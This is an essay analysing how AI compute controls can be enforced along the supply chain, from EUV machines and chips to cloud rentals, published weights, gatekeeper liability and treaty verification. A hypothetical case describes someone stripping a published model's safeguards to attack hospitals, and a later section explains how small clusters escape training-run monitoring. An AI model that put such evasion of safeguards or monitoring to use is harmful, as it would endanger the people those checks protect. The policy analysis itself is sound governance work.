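1. Each stage involves more companies and people than the one before.
2. The controlled thing gets smaller and easier to move, and ends up as a file that anyone can copy.
3. Lawful and unlawful uses look more and more alike.
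4. More countries are involved, each with its own laws and interests.
5. Mistakes become harder to reverse.

Large numbers and similar-looking uses make violations harder to notice. Mobility, borders and irreversible mistakes make them harder to stop.

### Counting machines, chips and copies

ASML sold 48 EUV machines in 2025, four more than the year before, according to *Financial performance*, a chapter of its annual report. Three companies (TSMC, Samsung and Intel) run leading-edge foundries, and by the OECD's figure TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced chips.

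Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* tracks five designers (Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei) that account for the large majority of AI computing capacity. The quarterly estimates in Epoch AI's *AI chip production* add up to about 9 million chips for 2025. The true number is probably higher, because the data for the last quarter are incomplete and have no figures for AMD. Most of the estimates could be off by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction.

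The number of companies that rent out AI chips is less certain. SemiAnalysis' *ClusterMAX™ 2.0* (2025) tracked 209 in November 2025, up from 124 in October 2024. A directory described in viabandwidth's *State of GPU Cloud 2026 Q3* (2026) lists 588, but viabandwidth had confirmed only 157 as direct operators, so 588 is best treated as an upper limit.

The best-known download figure for published models comes from Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, who said in March 2025 that Llama models had passed a billion downloads. That total covers every version and includes repeated and automated downloads. Nobody has a reliable count of the separate copies of any one model.

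| Stage | Companies | Units | Quality of the figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV machines | 1 | 48 sold in 2025 | Audited accounts |
| Leading-edge foundries | 3 | No comparable count | TSMC's 90% share is an estimate |
| AI chip designers | 5 large ones | See next row | Leaves out smaller designers |
| AI chips | Thousands of buyers, uncounted | About 9 million sold in 2025, of which Nvidia and AMD sold 3.9 million | Estimate, incomplete |
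| Cloud providers renting AI chips | 209, or at most 588 | Customers uncounted | November 2025 and July 2026 |
| Published weights | Anyone with a copy | Over 1 billion downloads of all Llama models by March 2025 | Developer's claim; copies unknown |

The number of targets an agency must monitor barely changes between the toolmaker and the chip designers, but it jumps once the designers ship their products. With 1,000 inspections a year, an agency could visit each of the EUV machines ASML sold in 2025 about 20 times. The same number of inspections would cover one in every 3,900 of the chips that Nvidia and AMD sold.

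The size of controlled items affects enforcement as much as their number does. An EUV machine weighs roughly 180 tonnes, and ASML's engineers have to assemble it on site. Foreign Policy's *Chinese Firms Are Evading Chip Controls* (2023) points out that controlled chips can usually fit in a shoebox. Llama 3.1's weights fit on a hard drive. An inspector who counts a smuggler's servers may find that some are missing, but a count can't reveal that someone has copied the weights, because the original stays where it was.

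### How much BIS can watch

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) is responsible for most of the enforcement of American chip controls. Its entire budget for the 2026 fiscal year was $235 million, according to Mondaq's *BIS Seeks Significant Funding Increase for FY 2027 Impacting Export Controls Enforcement*. That is roughly the price of one EUV machine. In its *BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025), the bureau had asked for $303 million and 830 positions.

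The bureau's head, Jeffrey Kessler (2026), in *FY27 BIS Budget*, told a House committee in July that the enforcement unit had $122 million, 299 positions and 25 officials stationed abroad. A year earlier there had been 12 export control officers overseas, according to Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025). If those 25 officials had to follow every AI chip that Nvidia and AMD sold in 2025, each would have a heavy load:

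3.9 million chips ÷ 25 officials = 156,000 chips per official

The calculation overstates the problem in some ways. Many of these chips never leave the United States, and about half a million were H20s, which Nvidia made for China. Chips also travel in servers and racks, so officials deal with orders rather than single processors. But the same officials are also responsible for every other controlled product. One of the cases Kessler listed, for example, concerned microelectronics and automotive software from the German company Bosch.

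For the 2027 fiscal year, BIS requested $301 million for enforcement, 669 positions and 65 officials abroad. With 65 officials, the same chips would come to 60,000 per official. The request would expand the bureau much faster than in the past. According to the GAO, Congress's audit office, funded positions rose only from 403 to 585 between fiscal years 2013 and 2024, and BIS used the largest recent increases mainly for controls on Russia and a new office on communications technology. Epoch AI estimates that the total computing capacity of AI chips has meanwhile more than tripled each year since 2022.

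Officials don't need to follow every chip, however. Foreign Policy's article proposed that sellers register each controlled chip with BIS, which would then check a random sample. It estimated that 5,000 inspections a year would give more than 90% confidence that nobody was smuggling chips by the thousand. The arithmetic still works reasonably well with today's sales:

chance of finding a diverted chip = 1 − (1 − share diverted)^inspections

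With 5,000 inspections, or 200 for each of the 25 officials, this chance reaches 90% when smugglers have diverted about 0.046% of the 3.9 million chips. That is roughly 1,800 chips, or about as many as 25 large racks hold.

Sampling therefore makes inspectors much more likely to notice large-scale smuggling, if buyers can't fool them, but it does less to stop it. By the time an inspector finds one chip missing, the other 1,799 may already be in China. Foreign Policy cites American officials who say that Russian and Chinese military buyers can set up a shell company in "mere days", while discovering the smuggling can take years.

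The penalties BIS collects are some further evidence for the claim. By Kessler's account, they rose from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025. The large settlements he mentions, with Applied Materials, Cadence and Bosch, all involve established companies with assets and American business to lose. A smuggler's shell company has little worth seizing. The big fines suggest that each investigator's time achieves more upstream, but they don't prove that BIS prevents a larger share of violations there, since nobody knows how many it missed.

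### Where the chain gets narrow again

The number of companies stops growing before the chain reaches the model. Five American companies held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and only a small number of developers can afford the largest training runs. Supervising those five cloud companies and their largest customers is much easier than tracking 9 million chips. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) argues that regulators can concentrate on the few customers who build frontier systems and leave other cloud users alone. It compares cloud providers to airlines, which must verify passengers' identities and sometimes refuse them boarding.

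This exception to the claim is real but limited, because violators choose whom to deal with. Few providers can supply a developer that needs 50,000 linked chips, so checks at the biggest ones would probably catch it. A developer that needs 758 H100s, just enough to put a rental over the American limit, may be able to try dozens of the 209 providers, and only one of them has to be careless. Someone who wants to run a small published model needs only a good graphics card.

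Smaller providers are also spread across more countries. The viabandwidth directory covers 48 countries, whereas an EUV export needs one government's approval, even if Washington has influence over that decision. Heim and colleagues warn that AI work could move to countries with weaker oversight unless many countries adopt similar rules.

As BIS tightened its chip controls, Chinese demand moved to data centres in Southeast Asia, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). This complicates the claim that enforcement gets harder further down the chain, because controls on one stage can send more potential violators to the next. Rented computing looks harder to police partly because the chip controls were effective enough to push buyers into renting.

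The American test of where a customer's parent company has its headquarters also depends on information from abroad. A company registered in Malaysia may have a Singaporean owner that belongs to a Beijing firm, and the Malaysian government has little reason to hurry an American investigation. Fulcrum's *The US-China AI Chip War* describes leaders in Southeast Asia as walking a "geopolitical tightrope" as they pursue digital investment. Foreign jurisdictions therefore do make enforcement harder for neoclouds, but less so for Amazon, Microsoft and Google, since a US court can order them to produce records.

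### Which mistakes can be undone

If mistakes became steadily harder to reverse, rented computing would be worse than sold chips. In fact it is much better:

| Mistake | Remedy | What the wrong party keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Selling a tool to the wrong factory | Stop servicing it, so that fewer of its chips work after a year or more | The machine, and what its engineers learn from it |
| Making chips for a false customer | Halt further batches | Everything already delivered |
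| Selling chips to a smuggler | Refuse support and new orders | Chips that may run for years |
| Renting computing to a banned tenant | End the rental within minutes | Any model it has downloaded |
| Giving a criminal access to a closed model | Suspend the account | The answers it has collected |
| Publishing a dangerous model | None | A copy |

Toolmakers keep some control after a sale because their machines need maintenance. Chip designers have hardly any until chips require an operating licence. Cloud providers keep most of their control, and so do developers that sell access to a model without releasing its weights. A developer that publishes the weights loses all control over the model. The premise about reversing mistakes therefore holds only for two events in the chain, the sale of a chip and the release of a model's weights.

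American officials have run into the first of these. By early June 2026, the Commerce Department had issued guidance about chips sold to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. FDD (2026), the Washington think tank that favours strict controls, reports that the guidance let firms keep running controlled equipment they had already bought without a licence until further notice. The November rule on rented computing gives BIS legal authority over some installed chips if their use changes. This is much less useful than a provider's ability to switch off an account, because BIS first has to find out that the use has changed.

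A cloud provider can stop a known offender more easily than a chip seller can, but it may be no more likely to recognise one.

### Leaks near the start of the chain

Upstream controls fail too, and their failures can be enormous. Applied Materials sent controlled machines to SMIC, and Cadence sold design software to a Chinese military university. TSMC made more than two million dies that apparently ended up with Huawei. In Epoch AI's estimates, an Ascend 910B, which uses one such die, does about 0.35 times the work of an H100. If all the dies went into working chips:

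2 million dies × 0.35 ≈ 700,000 H100s

Grunewald and Fist's median estimate is that 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024. Even if every one was as powerful as an H100, the failure at a single foundry, TSMC, supplied five times as much computing power. TSMC made the dies over more than a year, and some must have been faulty or wasted, but the difference is too large for that to matter much.

A count of violations doesn't measure how much damage each one does. A foundry might prevent 99 out of 100 attempts while a chip distributor prevents 80, yet the one that gets past the foundry could do more damage than the 20 that get past the distributor. The claim that enforcement gets harder further down the chain still holds, because it is only about the share of violations prevented. But officials who care about computing power should count chips, and on that measure the advantage of working upstream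 is smaller and less reliable.

Many sales that people call leaks are legal. China still accounted for about a third of ASML's machine sales in 2025, down from 41% a year earlier, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML projects USD71 billion in revenue by 2030*. Most of those sales were lawful because governments chose to ban only the more advanced machines. Whether that choice was wise is a separate question from how well they enforce the ban.

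Enforcement seems to have been excellent for EUV machines, with no public evidence that a complete one has reached a Chinese factory. Knowledge and spare parts have moved more easily. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype EUV machine with help from former ASML engineers and parts from older ASML equipment, though it had not yet produced working chips. Even at this stage, with one supplier and 48 machines, enforcement involves more than controlling large objects, because engineers' skills are as mobile as anything downstream.

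### Slow effects and harmless users

A control on chipmaking tools takes a long time to affect any AI model. Foundries order EUV machines a year or more ahead, making a chip takes about three months, and a large training run may take more than two months. Refusing to supply a machine today therefore can't change which models developers have for almost a year and a half, plus the time needed to install the machine, package the chips and build a data centre. Existing chips keep working in the meantime. A cloud provider, by contrast, can stop a training run the same day.

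Controls on chipmaking tools have lasting effects. Seven years after China's only EUV licence lapsed, SMIC still fits only about half as many transistors into the same area as TSMC does for Nvidia's newest chips. Such controls suit a government that wants to slow a rival for a decade, but they don't help against an attack planned for next month.

It also affects many people who pose no danger. EUV machines print phone and computer processors as well as AI chips, and ASML reports that demand related to PCs and smartphones picked up during 2025. That year ASML also sold 279 of its older deep ultraviolet machines, which factories use for everything from memory to car parts. BIS's foundry rule now requires a licence for a Chinese phone processor that nobody would use to train a large model. Officials can enforce such a rule because nobody has to find out what the chip is for.

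Uses are hard to tell apart upstream as well as downstream. A tool in an advanced chip factory could serve an army or a phone company, and nobody can tell which by looking at it. Upstream rules avoid this problem by banning a destination or a type of customer instead of a use. Cloud rules can do the same, and the limit on renting to companies from restricted countries mostly does. Enforcement becomes difficult when a rule depends on purpose, and rules are more likely to depend on purpose near the model because that is where people start to do different things with the technology.

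### Trading ease for precision

Easy enforcement is only one of the things a rule needs. Another is precision, which is the share of the stopped projects that were actually harmful:

precision = harmful projects stopped ÷ all projects stopped

Suppose a country has 1,000 AI projects, of which ten are harmful. A ban on advanced tools eventually stops 900 of the projects, including nine of the harmful ones. Developers who watch how customers use their models stop only 20 projects, but five of those are harmful. The numbers are invented, but they show the trade:

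| Control | Harmful projects stopped | Harmless projects stopped | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on tools | 9 of 10 | 891 | 1% |
| Monitoring by developers | 5 of 10 | 15 | 25% |

Which is better depends on what the government wants. If it wants to hold back another country's entire AI industry, the 891 projects are part of the target and the ban is quite precise. If it wants to protect hospitals from criminals, the ban does great harm to innocent people, and the criminals can still rent chips in a country that has them. Sastry and colleagues recommend using controls on compute only for risks that justify acting before any harm occurs, and leaving small-scale computing alone. This advice is sensible because these controls can't distinguish between users.

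The strongest of the five premises is that the things to be controlled become smaller and easier to copy further down the chain. The main exception is rented computing, where the chips stay with the provider and the tenant can take away only the results. The growing number of companies makes small violations harder to prevent, but not the largest ones, because few suppliers could support them. The spread across countries matters most for smaller cloud providers. Telling lawful uses from unlawful ones is a serious problem only for rules that depend on purpose. Mistakes do not consistently become harder to reverse further down the chain.

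Nobody has measured the share of violations prevented at any stage, because successful violations mostly leave no record. The claim that enforcement gets harder further down the chain is therefore a reasonable judgement about tools and published weights, which are at opposite ends, but a doubtful one about the stages between them. It is more defensible to say that controls nearer the model can be more precise than those nearer the tools, but usually take more effort to enforce.

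Two cases don't fit even this version. Checks on the largest customers of the largest cloud providers are fairly easy and fairly precise, because there are few such customers and a provider can cut one off without affecting the others. Controls on weights that a developer has already published are neither easy nor precise, because stopping a criminal from running a downloaded model would require a government to watch or restrict everyone who owns a capable computer.

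The attack on Hugging Face shows why a more precise rule can be worth the extra effort. Tool controls could have prevented it only by denying advanced chips to American developers in general. A rule about how developers isolate dangerous tests would have applied to the conduct that went wrong. Officials could easily have found OpenAI, but they would have needed someone with access to its systems to recognise the warning signs weeks earlier.

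## Ways of dividing the duties

OpenAI, its cloud provider and the makers of its chips all helped to make the attack on Hugging Face possible, but only OpenAI could see the warning signs. A law that divides duties along the supply chain has to account for such differences. Two theories from American legal scholarship are useful here. One places a duty on whoever can avoid a harm most cheaply, and the other places it on companies whose help an offender needs.

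### Cheapest avoiders and gatekeepers

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi developed the first theory for accidents in the 1960s and 1970s. He wanted the law to keep their total cost as low as possible. Pardolesi and Tassone, in *Guido Calabresi on Torts*, list three parts of that total: the injuries and the precautions against them, the cost of spreading losses, and the cost of running the system.

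Ordinary negligence law makes a court decide whether the defendant should have taken a precaution. Judge Learned Hand put the test as a formula in 1947. A defendant is negligent if it skipped a precaution for which:

cost of precaution < probability of harm × size of harm

A court that follows Calabresi asks who was in the best position to compare the cost of precautions with the harm they would prevent, and to act on the answer. The court makes that party pay for the harm instead of making the comparison itself. That gives the party its own reasons to take every precaution worth its price.

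Suppose a sale of computing power carries a 1% chance of an attack on a hospital that would cause $50 million in damage, an expected loss of $500,000. The chip seller could remove the risk by sending an inspector for $20,000, the cloud provider by searching ownership records for $5,000, and the hospital by replacing its computers for $2 million. If all three measures would work equally well, the cloud provider should carry the duty because its measure costs the least.

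In practice, companies seldom know one another's costs. *Least-Cost Avoidance* (Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa, 2007) shows that liability can then fail to prevent harm even when everyone is solvent and rational. Suppose a chip seller and a cloud provider could each prevent an expected loss of $100,000 with a check that costs $60,000. If each thinks there is an even chance that a court will blame the other, each expects to pay $50,000 on average. That is less than the cost of the check, so neither does it.

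A regulator can solve this by assigning the check to one party in advance and fining that party whenever it doesn't make the check, even if no one is hurt. Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa acknowledge assuming an ideal regulator, one that industry hasn't captured. They also study cases where one party's care is enough, but a chip seller and a cloud provider often see different things, so a check by only one of them may not be enough.

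For a deliberate crime, the cheapest avoider is nearly always the criminal, who only has to refrain. But a criminal with no assets, in a country that won't extradite, may ignore both damages and fines. Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, asks when the law should turn instead to private parties who can disrupt misconduct by refusing to cooperate with it. Zittrain (2006), in *A History of Online Gatekeeping*, sets out his four conditions:

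1. The misconduct is serious, and no practicable penalty will deter the offenders.
2. The gatekeepers have too little reason of their own to prevent it.
3. The gatekeepers can and will prevent it reliably, whatever the offenders want and whoever else they could turn to.
4. Legal rules can get the gatekeepers to detect it at a reasonable cost.

Kraakman also counts what gatekeeping costs innocent third parties.

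### Testing foundries, chip sellers and cloud providers

The first condition is easy to meet for diversion to China, since American prosecutors can rarely reach the final buyer and a shell company has no assets to lose. It is much harder to meet for a developer such as OpenAI, which has assets and offices in California. Regulators can punish OpenAI directly, so they have less need to make its suppliers police it.

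The second condition holds at all three stages, because each company earns money from the customers it is supposed to suspect. Supermicro, for example, got a twentieth of its revenue from its suspect customer. *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (Tuch, 2017) lists this dependence among the known flaws of gatekeeping, along with gatekeepers' tendency to work harder at escaping liability than at preventing wrongdoing.

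Foundries do best on the third condition. A designer that TSMC turns away has few alternatives, and the main Chinese foundry is well behind TSMC. Foundries used to do badly on the fourth, because TSMC could not easily tell what Sophgo's dies were for. The presumption that advanced chips are controlled mostly fixes this, since counting transistors is easy. The innocent third parties are phone-chip designers and small Israeli firms, and the burden on them is considerable.

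Chip sellers only partly meet Kraakman's conditions. Nvidia can stop a buyer who wants 50,000 chips, but a buyer who wants 500 can try another distributor or buy second-hand. Detection is affordable for big orders, since even a $100,000 inspection would have cost 0.02% of the $510 million in servers that prosecutors say went to China in the spring of 2025. Kraakman's third condition is that gatekeepers "can and will" prevent misconduct, and sellers' willingness is in doubt because a Supermicro board member allegedly helped to deceive the company's own auditors.

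Cloud providers meet Kraakman's fourth condition for a customer's identity and the number of chips it rents, but not for its purpose. They fail the third condition for smaller customers, who can choose among some 200 providers. Kraakman's test therefore supports requiring cloud providers to check identity and quantity, though most of the benefit would come from checking large rentals. It gives little support to requiring them to discover a customer's purpose.

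Kraakman distinguishes three jobs for gatekeepers, which Zittrain calls whistleblower, bouncer and chaperone. A whistleblower reports what it happens to notice. A bouncer refuses customers on simple grounds, such as having a parent company in Beijing, and foundries and chip sellers can do this. A chaperone needs a close and continuing relationship with the client, like an accountant's. A cloud provider that rents out bare machines doesn't have that relationship with its customers. Microsoft may have it with OpenAI, and a developer that sells access to its own model certainly can have it with its users.

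According to Zittrain's history, American regulators could treat the internet lightly for years because a company usually hosted or carried the offending material and could take it down. File-sharing programs then let users deal with one another directly. Zittrain warned that regulators would respond by asking software developers to build in ways to recall or disable their programs. Published model weights have also removed the intermediary, and Representative Foster's plan for chips that need an operating licence is the kind of response Zittrain expected.

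### The record of money-laundering rules

Banks are the most thoroughly tested gatekeepers. Under the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, American banks must identify their customers and report suspicious activity and all cash transactions above $10,000. Egan and Heim modelled their plan for cloud providers on rules like these.

Mirko Nazzari and Peter Reuter reviewed the research and found no evidence that anti-money-laundering laws have deterred laundering, according to Global Anticorruption Blog's *Are Money Laundering Laws of Any Value?* (2025). One reason they give is that the United States and other rich countries pressed everyone else to adopt the rules but left out critical parts at home.

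Ronald Pol's estimates, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Anti-Money Laundering Fraud* (2021), are harsher. He calculates that authorities intercept about $3 billion of the $3 trillion that criminals make each year, or 0.1%, while businesses spend more than $300 billion on compliance. He concedes in his abstract, reproduced in climateerinvest's *Anti-money laundering* (2021), that the data are poorly validated. Money recovered is also a poor measure of success because it leaves out crimes prevented and criminals the reports helped to convict.

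The rules seem to work better as a source of evidence than as a barrier to crime. Criminal investigators at the US tax agency used bank filings in almost all their cases in the 2025 fiscal year (Bramwell, 2026, *Bank Secrecy Act Filings Used in Almost All IRS-CI Investigations*). In a GAO survey, 72% of federal law enforcement agencies had used such filings to find new suspects or widen an investigation.

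Most cash transaction reports go unread, however. The GAO counted about 167 million filed by financial institutions in fiscal years 2014 to 2023. Law enforcement opened about 5.4% of them, or some 9 million, in the Treasury's database, though agencies also search copies on their own systems. The $10,000 reporting threshold dates from 1972. Reg Report's *Report recommends raising threshold for filing cash transaction reports* (2024) notes that, adjusted for inflation, it would have been $72,880 in 2023, and that a threshold at that level would have cut the number of reports by at least 90%.

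The American limit on rented computing could become outdated in the same way. It takes fewer chips to reach the limit with each new generation, so it will apply to more and more ordinary customers.

The GAO also studied 11 banks, whose compliance costs in 2018 ranged from about $14,000 to $21 million, according to Reg Report's *Report outlines key tools law enforcement using to follow, prosecute money laundering* (2020). Smaller banks generally paid more in proportion to their size. Identity checks and reports to the government made up 57% of the total on average, according to Reg Report's *Smaller banks pay more for BSA compliance, report finds* (2020), and cloud rules would copy both duties.

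Making companies check their customers can harm some of those customers. In 2015 a Californian bank that handled much of the money Somalis in America sent home closed the accounts of the firms involved, because its profit from them did not justify the risk of being responsible for checking them. A data centre operator in Johor could similarly refuse any customer with a Chinese shareholder.

Reporting rules should work better for large compute rentals than for large cash deposits. Criminals can split a million dollars into small deposits and still spend all of it, but a developer who splits a training run among distant data centres loses speed. Large rentals are also much rarer than large cash deposits, so officials could read every report if the reporting threshold stays high enough.

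### One model under four arrangements

Imagine that a Malaysian company buys 10,000 H100s for its data centre. A year later it rents 2,000 of them for 60 days to a developer with its headquarters in Beijing. At 40% of peak speed, the developer can do:

2,000 × 989.5 trillion × 0.4 × 5.2 million seconds ≈ 4.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP

This is roughly what DeepSeek used for V3. The developer publishes the finished model. Someone in another country, unknown to these companies, downloads it, removes its safeguards and uses it to hack into hospitals' computer systems.

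The attacker commits a crime under any arrangement. The question is who else must act, and governments could answer it in four ways:

| Arrangement | Who must act, and when | What it misses here |
|---|---|---|
| State licensing upstream | The exporter and BIS, before the chips leave for Malaysia | A tenant who appears a year later |
| Customer checks by intermediaries | The chip seller before shipping, and the data centre before each rental | A smaller, longer rental, and everything after the developer downloads the model |
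| Duties on developers alone | The developer, before it publishes | A developer beyond the regulator's reach or below its threshold |
| Layered duties | All of these, then any site that hosts the model, once somebody warns it | Copies that people made before the warning |

Under pure upstream licensing, BIS would see a Malaysian buyer with Malaysian customers and would probably approve the sale. It could refuse all large sales to Malaysia, but that would also keep the bank and the university from renting the other 8,000 chips.

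Customer checks do better, because the rental amounts to 31.7 million TPP, well above the limit of 12 million, and the data centre would have to refuse it or apply for a licence. The November 2026 rule combines this kind of check with state licensing. But the developer could rent 700 chips, stay below the limit and finish the same run in 171 days. The data centre would have done nothing wrong, and the stranger would get the same model with a delay of less than four months.

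Placing duties only on developers would make the right company responsible for testing the model. But the company's training run used less than half of the 10²⁵ FLOP at which European law presumes systemic risk, and a twenty-fourth of California's threshold. European law also exempts publishers of smaller open models from most documentation requirements, though the developer would still have to provide a copyright policy and a summary of its training data. Neither would help a hospital. If regulators set a lower threshold, they would have to enforce it against a company in Beijing.

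In a layered arrangement, each company in the chain is responsible for what it can find out and prevent. The chip seller must ask how the data centre checks its customers. The data centre must identify the developer's parent company, count the chips and keep records. The developer must test the model before publishing it, and a site such as Hugging Face must remove the file if testers show it is dangerous. A company pays a fine for skipping its step even if no hospital is harmed, but it owes nothing for what the stranger does if it carried out that step properly.

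The EU's AI Act already divides duties among those who provide models, those who build systems on them and those who use the systems, as *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains. The paper argues that nobody can manage all the risks upstream, because some arise only when a company connects a model to particular tools. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) adds that developers know their models' flaws and users know how they will apply the models, but each lacks the other's knowledge. Neither paper covers chips, but the same reasoning extends to them.

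*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a register of who holds each layer of an AI system, including compute, so that a court can assign liability for a failure to whoever controlled the layer that failed. This would work well for a data centre that lost a customer's records, but it would not make the chip seller in the Malaysian case liable, because the chips worked as they were supposed to. To address misuse, sellers need a duty about how they choose customers, in addition to one about defects.

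Layering is worth its cost only if the checks are reasonably independent:

share of attempts that get through = (1 − a) × (1 − b) × (1 − c)

If three companies run independent checks that each catch half of attempts, only 12.5% get past all three. But if all three rely on the same ownership certificate, a forgery that passes the first check passes the others too, so 50% get through. Companies at different layers should therefore check different things, such as ownership records, electricity use and the finished model. *Multiple Gatekeepers* criticises earlier scholarship for imagining a single gatekeeper when real deals have several that depend on one another. Naming each company's task in advance prevents the free-riding that Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa describe.

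Under layered duties, the hospital may have nobody to sue for its loss, since every supplier may have met its own duty. Strict liability for the developer would give the hospital someone to sue, but a hospital in Ohio would struggle to collect from a company in Beijing. Compulsory insurance or a fund paid for by large developers would be more dependable. Iris Marion Young's idea of shared responsibility without blame partly justifies such a fund.

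### Where the parties want the duties to fall

Most of the parties favour duties that fall mainly on someone else. Nvidia says that the government sets policy and the company complies, which leaves the decision with officials. Its new requirement puts the work of checking chips on foreign neoclouds.

Cloud companies have been more willing to accept customer checks than limits on where they may build. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, called for know-your-customer methods in 2023, as Egan and Heim note. In February 2025 he asked the Trump administration to drop the Diffusion Rule's caps on chips for friendly countries. A company of Microsoft's size can afford a compliance department, so customer checks burden it less than they would a small rival.

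Anthropic wants duties on both chip exporters and AI developers. In April 2025 it asked BIS to lower the number of chips that buyers in many countries could get without a licence, and to spend more on enforcement. Strict chip controls also hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors. In September 2025 it endorsed California's SB 53, which regulates Anthropic itself. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 in 2024, arguing that such rules belonged with the federal government. After the attack on Hugging Face, it asked California for a tougher law than SB 53.

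BIS keeps the final decision but now expects chip sellers to find out how data centres check their customers. Representative Moolenaar welcomed the November rule in a statement from the Select Committee on the CCP, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), and said that America's most advanced chips "are simply not for sale to our foremost enemy". The title overstates what the rule does, because the rule still doesn't cover small rentals or data centres in the United States.

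Beijing rejects this whole division of duties. Liu Chang, a spokesperson for its embassy in Washington, said in July that supply chains result from markets and companies' choices, and that "arbitrary disruption" of them serves nobody (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). He was responding to the three chip bills, months before the rule on rented computing. His appeal to the market is less persuasive because Beijing has told its own companies to stop buying from Nvidia.

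Countries that host data centres have accepted some duties over chips that leave their territory. Since July 2025, Malaysia has required a permit and 30 days' notice to export or transship advanced American AI chips. This rule addresses smuggling, but it does not cover Chinese companies that rent data centre capacity in Johor, and these tenants are part of the reason investors build there.

Critics of the large technology companies worry about who benefits from these duties. In *Computational Power and AI*, written for the AI Now Institute, Vipra and Myers West (2023) argue that scarce compute already strengthens the dominant firms, and that any intervention needs careful calibration. Customer checks could strengthen those firms further, as the figures for small banks suggest. Heim and colleagues expect only a limited effect on competition, because their scheme covers customers who spend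 tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. The American limit is lower. At $2 an hour per chip, 758 H100s cost about $13 million for a year, and $5.6 million for the 153 days needed to train a model like V3. Small providers have customers of that size, so Heim and colleagues' reassurance doesn't apply to the American rule.

Large suppliers also gain authority over other firms. *The New Gatekeepers* describes how regulators require firms to write inspection rights into contracts and to punish partners who break the rules. It finds this promising for agencies short of money, but warns that a badly designed scheme can give firms unaccountable power. A neocloud that Nvidia wrongly cuts off can't appeal to a court as easily as one that BIS refuses. A right to written reasons and a quick review by BIS would help.

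### Slowing frontier training by agreement

All four arrangements try to keep compute from particular users. Some people instead want to use control of compute to slow frontier training for everyone, under an international agreement. The 2026 letter "Pacing the Frontier" takes up this idea. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, proposed a more unilateral version in 2023, in which the United States would sell its best chips only to buyers who accept minimum safety standards.

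An agreement between rivals needs a way to catch cheating. Yonadav Shavit described one in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), and it works roughly as follows:

1. Governments track advanced chips from the factory, so that nobody can build up a secret stock.
2. Each chip occasionally records a fingerprint of the model it is training.
3. The developer keeps a full record of every large training run.
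4. Inspectors examine a random sample of chips and check that each fingerprint matches a run the developer declared.

A large run uses thousands of chips for weeks, so even a small sample would probably include some of them. The second step requires changes to the chips' built-in software, which no government yet mandates. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Mauricio Baker and colleagues suggest adding separate monitoring devices and whistleblower protections so the system doesn't depend on one method. They acknowledge that much of the technology still has to be built and tested.

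The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that thinks superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone, published a draft treaty in November 2025. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, which would have made DeepSeek's V3 illegal. It would also require countries to monitor any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s. An unmonitored cluster of 16 H100s, running at 40% of peak speed, would need five years to reach the training limit.

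Small clusters would make such a treaty very hard to verify. Sixteen H100s fit in two servers and draw about 20 kilowatts, so no satellite or power company would detect them. A treaty that limited only the largest runs would be easier to verify, because 100,000 H100s draw about 125 megawatts, but inspectors would still have to account for nearly all chips. If they lost track of 1% of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce in 2026, the missing chips would have the computing power of 230,000 H100s. Gathered in one place, those chips could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in under two weeks.

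Better training methods would also weaken any fixed cap. The draft treaty would therefore also restrict some research on algorithms, which would mean policing what scientists write and say. That is far more intrusive than counting chips and much harder to verify.

Another objection is that a pause might only postpone the race. If factories kept making chips while developers waited, training could resume with many more chips and advance faster than before. Slowing chip production too would avoid this, but it would raise the price of computing for everyone, including hospitals. A cap would also protect the companies that already have the best models from newcomers.

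The political problem is probably greater than the technical one. The United States can't impose such a limit alone, since Huawei makes chips that American law doesn't control, and an American cap without a Chinese one would give China the lead. China would have to admit inspectors and accept monitored chips, though it already suspects that Nvidia's chips contain back doors. The United States would have to open its own laboratories and military data centres on the same terms. An agreement would be easier to reach if both governments came to fear the models more than each other.
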